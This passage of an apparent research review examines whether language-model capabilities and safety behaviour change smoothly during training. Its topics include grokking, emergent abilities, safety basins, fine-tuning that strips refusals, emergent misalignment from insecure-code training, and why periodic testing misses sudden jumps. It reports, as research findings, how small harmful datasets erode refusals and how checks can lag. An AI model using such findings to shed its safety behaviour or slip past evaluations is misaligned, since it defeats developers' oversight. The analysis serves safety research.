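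Pretraining differs from these experiments because a language model sees most of its text only about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless report "local grokking" in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. They examined ten checkpoints and grouped training texts by when their loss settled. Accuracy on related benchmark questions rose after the loss settled, and the delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn.

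Training loss had almost no correlation with accuracy on maths questions (−0.04). Two measures of how the model routes text through its experts correlated strongly with that accuracy (−0.95 and 0.92). As training went on, the model routed different texts more similarly, even after its loss on them had stopped falling.

The jumps are sharp partly because Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so accuracy within a group must rise around that step. Two quantities that both drift steadily over a handful of checkpoints will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

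In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the OLMoE study fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the effect may not come from pretraining alone. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They separated test sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. The 60-million-parameter model usually reached 80% accuracy on the unseen phrases 100 to 900 steps later than on the seen ones, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. A continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, generally rose over the same period.

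This effect is milder than the original. The lag is hundreds of steps instead of hundreds of thousands, and the training loss is still falling. Muckatira and colleagues also selected five grammatical patterns from 67, partly because those five showed a significant lag. The result therefore shows that delayed generalisation can happen in pretraining, but not how common it is.

Reinforcement learning has produced more abrupt rises. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, made almost no progress on a set of programming puzzles for a long time before its success rate surged. Nemotron-14B, from a different model family, showed the same pattern on another set. In both cases, success on the training problems themselves jumped, whereas in the original experiment training accuracy had been nearly perfect all along. With further training, the smaller model's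 performance eventually collapsed.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such plateaus can arise when a model trains on a mixture of short and long problems. After the reward on short problems levels off, their gradients continue to improve features that the long problems need. The reward on long problems stays near zero until those features are good enough, then rises quickly. A guarantee that the return will not fall would hold throughout the plateau but would not predict the coming change.

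### What a smooth loss leaves open

None of this refutes L-smoothness, because a loss can satisfy the descent lemma at every step of a run that ends in a sudden jump. Take a model with two parameters and the training loss

f(w, u) = ½w² + 0.00005u²

The first term measures errors on the training data, and the second is a small L2 penalty on u. The largest curvature is 1, so L = 1 and any learning rate below 2 is safe. Gradient descent starts at w = 1 and u = 1 with η = 1. The first step sets w to 0 and cuts the loss from about 0.5 to 0.00005. After that, each step multiplies u by 0.9999, and the loss keeps falling by amounts too small to notice.

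Suppose the model answers a new question correctly only when u is below a certain threshold, and that this threshold ranges from 0.09 to 0.11 across questions. Test accuracy stays at zero for about 22,000 steps and then climbs to 100% over the next 2,000. No step changes u by more than 0.0001. If the model instead refused harmful requests only while u was above those thresholds, the same run would remove every refusal, and the loss curve would be identical.

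A stable training loss is therefore poor evidence of stable behaviour. In Nanda and colleagues' network, even the test loss did not reflect the change for thousands of steps, so a developer who checked only the test loss would have missed it too.

Limiting the change per step does not help much either, because small changes add up over a long run. In Power and colleagues' run, held-out accuracy rose by about 99 percentage points over roughly 900,000 steps, an average of about 0.0001 points per step.

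It is unclear how often this matters outside small experiments. The longest delays occurred when the network trained many times on a small dataset. Fine-tuning for many passes on a few thousand examples resembles those conditions more closely than pretraining does. But a pretrained model already has useful features, which should shorten or remove the delay if Kumar and colleagues are right.

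## Sudden gains in capability

Grokking experiments mostly use small networks and artificial tasks. The claim that full-sized language models also gain abilities suddenly came from comparing models of different sizes. Researchers have since argued over whether the models change abruptly or only their scores do. The answer matters for any guarantee that an update will not give a model a dangerous skill or take away a useful one.

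### Emergent abilities and the reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As scale increases, scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing and then rise well above it.

| Task | Model family | Parameters at which the ability appeared | Training compute (operations) |
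|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling word senses apart | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

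The last row shows that a failure at one model size could be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance at Word in Context when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. They found that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

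Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same GPT-3 outputs by accuracy and by the number of wrong tokens. The models had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiplying 2-digit numbers and adding 4-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were more accurate than chance. They also created jumps on purpose, using image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. These networks seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a cutoff.

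Part of their evidence used an "emergence score", which divides the total gain across model sizes by a typical step between neighbouring sizes (the root of the median squared step). This score depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. Four models with accuracies of 2%, 6%, 15% and 80% give an emergence score of about 9, while accuracies of 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 80% give 780, although both series end with a jump of at least 65 points.

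Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that real jumps might exist. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored close to chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

### Fifty tokens that must all be right

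The metric argument is easy to check with arithmetic. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵⁰.

| Per-token accuracy, p | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answers right | Slope, 50p⁴⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 22% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 31 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

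The slope never exceeds 50, so the whole-answer score is Lipschitz in the per-token accuracy p, but the constant, K = 50, equals the length of the answer in tokens. For a 4,096-token answer, the bound allows a fall of 0.001 in p to change the score by up to 4.1, which is vacuous because the score can't change by more than 1. The true change can still be close to 1, since the share of right answers drops from 100% to 1.7% if p falls from 1 to 0.999.

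A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.90, the model has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it seem to lack an ability that it has weakly.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. If errors cluster in a few answers, more answers are entirely correct than if errors were independent. With an average per-token accuracy of 0.99, anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-token answers could be entirely correct. Whole-answer accuracy can therefore change a lot while per-token accuracy stays the same.

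Multiple-choice grading is more abrupt, because the score for one question is a step function that goes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the top-ranked one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a hidden score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale and a test that records only whether that score has passed a threshold. But the average over many questions with different thresholds rises gradually. A whole benchmark's score jumps only if many answers become correct at about the same time, for example because they all depend on one skill.

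### Which score matters

Per-token accuracy is clearly the better metric for forecasting because it changes more gradually than whole-answer accuracy. A developer who sees it rise from 0.90 to 0.97 can predict the coming gain in capability, whereas one who looks only at whole answers sees almost no change until late.

The jump in the harsh metric may still be real. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an attack on a computer network may fail if any of its steps fails. Where only the complete answer does good or harm, a guarantee has to limit the whole-answer rate. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on whether a metric reflects actual mastery of the task.

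The right score also depends on how people use the model. Someone who can easily check answers can keep trying until one is right. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer, so a model that looks incapable on a one-attempt test may already be useful to a persistent attacker. A per-token score would have shown that the model was close.

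Harsh metrics amplify losses as well as gains. In the 50-token example, an update that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97 cuts the share of right answers from 61% to 22%. A guarantee that p will fall by no more than 0.02 would hold, but it would be of little use to a developer who needs whole answers to be right.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the metric explanation by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main runs each used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion.

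Models of different sizes scored about the same at a given loss. On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

The threshold persisted under continuous metrics. On the two exam benchmarks, the probability the model gave to the right option also started to rise at around the same loss. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was less clear-cut because it also improved at losses above the threshold. Du and colleagues respond that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task.

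The scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends at the threshold, like a ReLU, rather than jumping. Such a function is Lipschitz, but it is not L-smooth if the bend is a sharp corner. The finding is a bigger problem for extrapolation than for a limit on the change per update, because the slope after the bend can't be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar loss thresholds for recalling sequences given earlier in the input. One recall ability appeared at a loss just above 0.1 and another at about 0.065, regardless of model size. These values aren't comparable to the threshold of 2.2, because the data and the loss are different. A developer therefore can't apply a threshold from one training set to another, and has to find each one by watching a model cross it.

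### The same training, different abilities

Most plots of emergence show one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

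As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a sharp jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. The population of runs as a whole also changed abruptly once, when successful runs first appeared at three layers or two attention heads per layer.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, and the runs still formed two groups. The maximum of a fixed set of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so this measure cannot add a jump, and the split was not an artefact of exact matching.

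Repeating all of pretraining for a language model would have taken too much compute, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored close to 0% because they could not produce an answer in the right format. With 10%, some still scored close to 0%, while others reached 25% (the level of guessing) or more. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 learned the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, learned it reliably with 10%.

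A pilot run is therefore weak evidence about the next run, even with identical settings. If 30% of runs acquire some ability, there is a 34% chance that none of three pilot runs will acquire it.

However, none of this is direct evidence about updates. Models of different sizes do not have the same parameters, so no smoothness condition connects them. Two training runs with different seeds start at different points and follow different paths, so a gap between the finished models does not show whether either path included a sudden change.

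### Jumps between checkpoints of one run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked individual training runs of Pythia, a family of openly released models. It covered five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Some capabilities appeared sharply and at random times, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needed.

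Induction heads are the best-understood case. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. This lets the model continue a repeated sequence that it never saw in training. The induction head relies on a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured the copying ability and its precursor in public checkpoints. It counted the copying ability as present when repetition improved the model's predictions by 2 nats, which makes the right token about 7.4 times as probable. It counted the precursor as present when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The paper then applied these thresholds, fixed in advance, to two generations of OLMo, a separate family of open models.

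| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying advantage, nats | Copying counted as present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion tokens |

OLMo-2 did not benefit from repeated text at the first checkpoint examined, but had fully acquired the ability to do so by 21 billion training tokens. Testing only for copying would have given no warning of this change, even though the precursor to the ability was already present.

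Models can also lose abilities. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training, and the score for matching earlier text fell from 0.93 to 0.36. A relative guarantee about that ability would have been false at some point during that decline.

Evidence on grammar is harder to interpret. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) trained a transformer on 100 million words and compared how well it predicted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. There is generally no gap at the start, and the study looks for when one appears. Accuracy depends only on which sentence in a pair is more probable, so a tiny change in the gap can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The checkpoints also get sparser (100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800), so a late separation is hard to date.

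*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses metrics without thresholds. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time, which would be unlikely if the jumps were only artifacts of the metrics.

All these comparisons are between checkpoints that are many updates apart. If an ability went from 0% to 100% between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, the average change would be only 0.1 percentage points per update. So the evidence is compatible with a Lipschitz condition on each update, but small changes can add up to a large one, as they do in grokking.

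### Reinforcement learning

The most abrupt rises come from reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a long plateau followed by a sudden surge, like the puzzle results in the previous section, when Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Part of the sharpness may come from the metric, which was the share of programs that pass every test and so gave no partial credit. But when the training reward also gives no partial credit, the scoring affects the model's updates as well as how the results look when plotted.

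A model with one parameter, θ, shows how capability can rise suddenly. The model succeeds with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and earns a reward of 1 for each success. The slope of its expected reward with respect to θ is P(1 − P). Gradient ascent with a learning rate of η = 1 adds this slope to θ at each update, so the model learns slowly when it rarely succeeds. Starting from P = 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 updates to reach 10%, and then only about 27 more to reach 90%.

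The return here is very smooth. Its curvature never exceeds 0.1, so the descent lemma guarantees improvement for any learning rate up to about 20, and the return does rise at every update. The sharp rise comes from the feedback between success and learning.

Real training depends on sampling successes, which makes the plateau less predictable. At P = 0.1%, a batch of 300 attempts has a 74% chance of containing no successes, which leaves nothing to learn from.

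### Indices that average many tasks

Aggregate measures of capability look much smoother. The research group Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier of its capabilities index has advanced linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though this concerns the pace of research rather than a model's scores.

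An index that averages many tasks can rise steadily even when performance on each task jumps suddenly. Suppose an index averages 100 tasks, and every 1,000 updates a different task goes from 0% to 100%. The index then rises almost linearly, by one point per 1,000 updates. If one of the tasks is dangerous, the index still rises by only one point when the model learns it.

Aggregate trends can also change speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the same index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from that date would have predicted only about half the gain that followed. But the index compares successive models, often from different companies, so it is poor evidence about how smoothly a single model changes when it is updated.

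### Testing at intervals

Developers cannot run a full set of tests after every update, so they test at intervals of training or compute and assume that little changes in between. If they knew the Lipschitz constant, they could calculate how long the interval can safely be. Suppose the limit on a dangerous-capability test is 20% and the current checkpoint scores 5%. If no update can raise the score by more than 0.01 percentage points, the next 1,500 updates are safe. In the one-parameter example, a single update can add about 6 points, so only the next two updates are safe. Nobody knows the constant for a real model, so developers have to guess the interval.

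Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints doesn't solve this. In the same example, the model scores 0.5% when tested at update 800 and 1% at update 900. A straight line through those scores predicts 1.5% at update 1,000 and 2% at update 1,100. Assuming that the score doubles every 100 updates gives 2% and 4%. The actual scores are 9% and 99%. Someone who knew how the model learned would instead plot 1/P, which falls by about 1 per update, and would predict roughly when the surge happens.

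*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that if capabilities can appear after a small increase in training or scale, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to smaller models offer limited insight into larger ones. It also notes that a capability may emerge suddenly even though its underlying mechanism develops gradually, which makes looking inside the model attractive. The OLMo results support this for induction heads, but researchers already knew their precursor. A dangerous skill that no model has yet shown may have no known precursor to watch for.

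More frequent tests shorten the delay between a jump in capability and its detection, but they don't eliminate it. A test at the next checkpoint will reveal the jump only after it has happened. That is soon enough if the model has only been training since the last test, but it may be too late if the model is an agent that learns while it acts on real systems.

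## Whether safety behaviour changes smoothly under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo a language model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests. One way to limit the damage is to keep the new parameters close to those of the aligned model, the version produced by safety training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for this approach in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

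They define a safety gap, G. Given some safety prompts and ideal answers to them, G is the model's average −log p on those answers, minus the lowest average that any model could reach. Let θ_s be the aligned model's parameters. The theorem assumes that, for a chosen distance ε, some constant K satisfies

|G(θ) − G(θ_s)| ≤ K‖θ − θ_s‖ whenever ‖θ − θ_s‖ ≤ ε

It follows that every fine-tuned model within that distance satisfies

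G(θ) ≤ G(θ_s) + Kε

The proof is a single substitution, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends on K. For a transformer without expert routing, some K nearly always exists, but it may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Chen and colleagues assume K without measuring it. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, a stronger penalty on distance from θ_s left a smaller gap, but the theorem predicts that for any K. The experiments also did not test refusals, because the "safety" data were general instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

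The bound is useful only if Kε is very small. G is an average KL divergence from the ideal answers, so the rate of unsafe answers can exceed the ideal rate by at most √(G/2). Guaranteeing an excess of at most 5 percentage points therefore requires G ≤ 0.005. If the aligned model is ideal and K = 10, ε can be at most 0.0005.

With a limit that small, fine-tuning may not be able to learn much. A companion theorem guarantees that fine-tuning lowers the new task's loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), where g is that loss's gradient and L its smoothness constant. As in the descent lemma, this gain requires a step of length ‖g‖/L, so it is assured only if ε is at least ‖g‖/L. With ‖g‖ = 1 and L = 100, ε would have to be at least 0.01, which is 20 times the safety limit.

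### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how safety changes as the weights of four aligned models are perturbed. The models had seven or eight billion parameters (the chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Mistral, and the chat model Vicuna). The researchers picked a random direction and moved each layer's weights along it by a fraction α of their norm. They gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

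For small α, the models kept refusing. Past a certain point they stopped refusing, though they still wrote fluent text. Peng and colleagues compare the steepness of this drop to a step function, and call the region where the models keep refusing the safety basin. Accuracy on exam questions declined gradually, which they take as evidence that the basin shape is specific to safety. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, reporting basins for maths and coding too.

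Peng and colleagues summarise each basin with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate for α between −0.5 and 0.5. LLaMA3 scored 90.4 when given LLaMA2's system prompt, LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. They report two scores for Vicuna, 73.3 and 77.4. All four unaltered models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less, so the score adds information about how safe the models are at nearby weights.

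These measurements cannot distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps per axis. If those steps cover the range used for VISAGE, neighbouring points are 0.05 apart, and a complete collapse between two of them is compatible with a Lipschitz constant of 20 per unit of α. That constant would be useful, because an update with α = 0.0005 could then change the attack success rate by at most 1 percentage point. But the measurements cover only random directions.

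### Random directions and training directions

Fine-tuning can move a model out of the basin very quickly. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on ten harmful examples for five epochs, and the model's attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. Vicuna's rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. When they mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, LLaMA2's rate stayed at 0.2%. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin, but this is true by definition if the basin is the region where the model is safe.

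Random directions are a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects safety because they almost entirely miss any small set of sensitive directions. Suppose safety depends on 100 directions in a model with 7 billion parameters. A random step of length 1 typically moves the model about √(100/7,000,000,000) = 0.00012 within those directions. An update aimed straight at them would move it as far with a step about 8,400 times shorter. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin using random directions, so a model can be in a wide basin by that definition even if a very short step in a sensitive direction would make it unsafe.

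Real updates tend to favour sensitive directions. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" in a model's internal activations. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing this direction cut the refusal rate from at least 92% to at most 6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Fine-tuning updates had 2.1 to 2.5 times as much weight along the refusal direction as along a random one. That excess is modest, and steering brought refusals back to only 37% in the best-recovering Llama model, compared with 92% originally, so the damage probably isn't confined to one direction.

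Models often lose only part of their safety behaviour during training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, adopt the view that safety collapses in a step at the basin's edge, but their own models do not fit it well. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen at random or by the size of the gradient each example produces.

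| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

If safety changed abruptly along these paths, we would expect most rates to be near 2% or near 100%. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also found a range of outcomes after fine-tuning three guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs, on harmless data. One model's refusal rate fell by 85 percentage points, while LlamaGuard-3 degraded only partly. Models with a more concentrated internal representation of safety degraded more, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

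Bach and colleagues also found that choosing which examples to train on protected safety better than limiting the size of each update. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on four tasks in turn and averaged its attack success rate over the run. The rate was 36.7% with ordinary training and 31.2% with gradient clipping, which shortens long updates. It fell to 10.2% when they chose examples with medium-sized gradients.

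### Harm that grows as the fourth power of time

If safety depends on a few directions, a developer might make sure that the fine-tuning gradient is perpendicular to them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that this protection does not last, because the gradient turns as training proceeds. Its argument treats each safety skill separately and measures harm by the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. Near an aligned model that already gives ideal answers,

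harm ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the change in the parameters and F is the matrix that TRPO uses to approximate the divergence between policies. The paper then sets three conditions:

1. Nearly all of F's curvature lies in a few sensitive directions.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start.
3. The vector Hg has a substantial component in those directions, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

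Under gradient flow, the parameters after a short time t have moved by

Δ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, by the second condition, but the second term has one, by the third condition, so the drift in those directions grows as t². Harm grows as the square of this drift, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the harm by 16.

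Suppose a model has two parameters, u and s, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −u − 0.2us and the safety loss is 50s². The fine-tuning gradient has no component along s at the start, but as u grows, the −0.2us term pushes s upwards, and s reaches about 0.1t² at time t. The safety loss is then 0.00005 at t = 0.1, 0.0008 at t = 0.2 and 0.0128 at t = 0.4.

Smoothness alone does not make an update safe. Both losses in this example are L-smooth, with constants of 0.2 and 100, and the fine-tuning loss falls throughout. The paper's proof also assumes a smooth model.

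The paper calls this degradation "structurally inevitable" under its conditions, which is too strong. If the safety loss in the example is changed to 50(s − 0.1u²)², its value, slope and curvature at the start stay the same, so all three conditions still hold. But training then moves along the curve s ≈ 0.1u², where the safety loss is almost zero, and the harm at t = 0.4 is less than a ten-millionth. The proof does not rule out such cases because it subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to turn during training, but only if the drift into them outweighs the turning.

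The theorem's assumption that the aligned model is already optimal for every safety skill is also doubtful. Peng and colleagues found that slightly altered copies of Vicuna-7B-v1.3, used without a system prompt, resisted harmful requests better than the original did. Away from the optimum, the safety loss has a slope, so fine-tuning can raise or lower the loss in direct proportion to t from the first step. The theorem also covers only an early period of unspecified length, and it applies to gradient flow, whereas developers usually fine-tune with AdamW.

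The experiments do not test the fourth-power law. They used two small models, fine-tuned either in full or with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. Another model then rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
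|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 items of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 harmful requests, answered | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training on maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but left LLaMA unchanged under LoRA, so harmless data often causes harm, but not always. An overlap score, which measures how far the finished update extends into the sensitive directions, separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones in full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. The team also found that F's largest eigenvalues dominate, as the first condition requires. But they estimated F from 100 answers in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain. They did not measure Hg or harm over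 time. Finding that harm multiplies by 16 when the time doubles would be much better evidence for the law.

### Sudden shifts during narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a surprising loss of safety in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour across many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the original finding, that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper also reports the same effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

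Some researchers have reported that the change is a phase transition, an abrupt switch at a particular point in training. Turner and colleagues (2025) found one using a rank-1 adapter, which can change a weight matrix along only one direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. One set of runs used a rank-1 adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

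To look for a transition inside the adapter, Rao and colleagues compared its position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. Their measure is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely. In the rank-1 run, the measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases. They report that the spike did not coincide with misaligned behaviour, but the behaviour data come from the rank-32 run, so that part of the evidence is weak.

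Misaligned behaviour itself did increase soon after training on risky advice began. It also fell sharply within the first 40 examples of safe advice, but mostly because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, this rapid recovery largely disappeared.

Like exact matching, their metric could make a gradual change look abrupt. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge model score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average falls steadily from 50 to 10, the share of answers below 30 rises from 2% to 98%, mostly while the average is between 40 and 20. Plotting the average score would show the decline from the start.

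Rao and colleagues say that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a candidate for refusals, the average loss per token on the text of a refusal. Across four sets of rewritten prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88% as this loss fell. A developer could track this loss at every fine-tuning step and see refusals weakening before any answer changes. The measure would not detect malicious answers to harmless questions, because refusing those questions was never the right response.

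Different kinds of misbehaviour also appear at different points in training. The workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment* scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint during fine-tuning on flawed medical data, and found that invented facts increased before malicious behaviour did. The timing of the transition therefore depends on which trait one measures.

Even a gradual change can happen too fast for periodic tests to catch, because fine-tuning runs are short. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites earlier work in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. A fall of 50 percentage points over five steps averages 10 points per step. When an ability appeared between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, the change averaged at most 0.1 points per step.

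Misalignment may appear during fine-tuning without any sign in the training objective. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned several large models to write insecure code for 40 steps and saved eight checkpoints. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill before misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole task by step 8 and was still safe. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill, but knowing when to stop would have required testing for misalignment. Changing the learning schedule seems less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

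### Measuring one loss along another's path

Kalra and colleagues, whose critical sharpness shows how far an update can go before it raises its own loss, extended the idea to two losses. Let d be the update direction for the loss being trained, f, so that a step changes the parameters by −ηd. Let G be another loss that the developer wants to protect. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η for which

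G(θ − ηd) > G(θ)

Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate. If G is quadratic along the step and initially falls, this equals

dᵀH_Gd / (d · ∇G)

where H_G is the Hessian of G. If G rises from the start, the critical rate is zero and the relative critical sharpness is infinite.

For example, let f = ½(x − 1)² and G = 5(x − 0.1)², starting at x = 0. The gradient of f is −1, so one step moves x to η. This step lowers f if η is below 2 but raises G if η is above 0.2. The critical sharpness of f is therefore 1, and the relative critical sharpness is 10. With η = 1, f drops from 0.5 to 0 while G rises from 0.05 to 4.05.

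Kalra and colleagues measured relative critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, using updates computed on mixtures of maths and general web text from pre-training. When the mixture was mostly maths, the relative critical sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other losses, so even a low learning rate would damage general language modelling. Adding web text reduced the sharpness of the web-text loss. When the mixture was almost all web text, maths and general knowledge limited the learning rate instead. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, and this mixture allowed the highest learning rate without harming any of the tasks.

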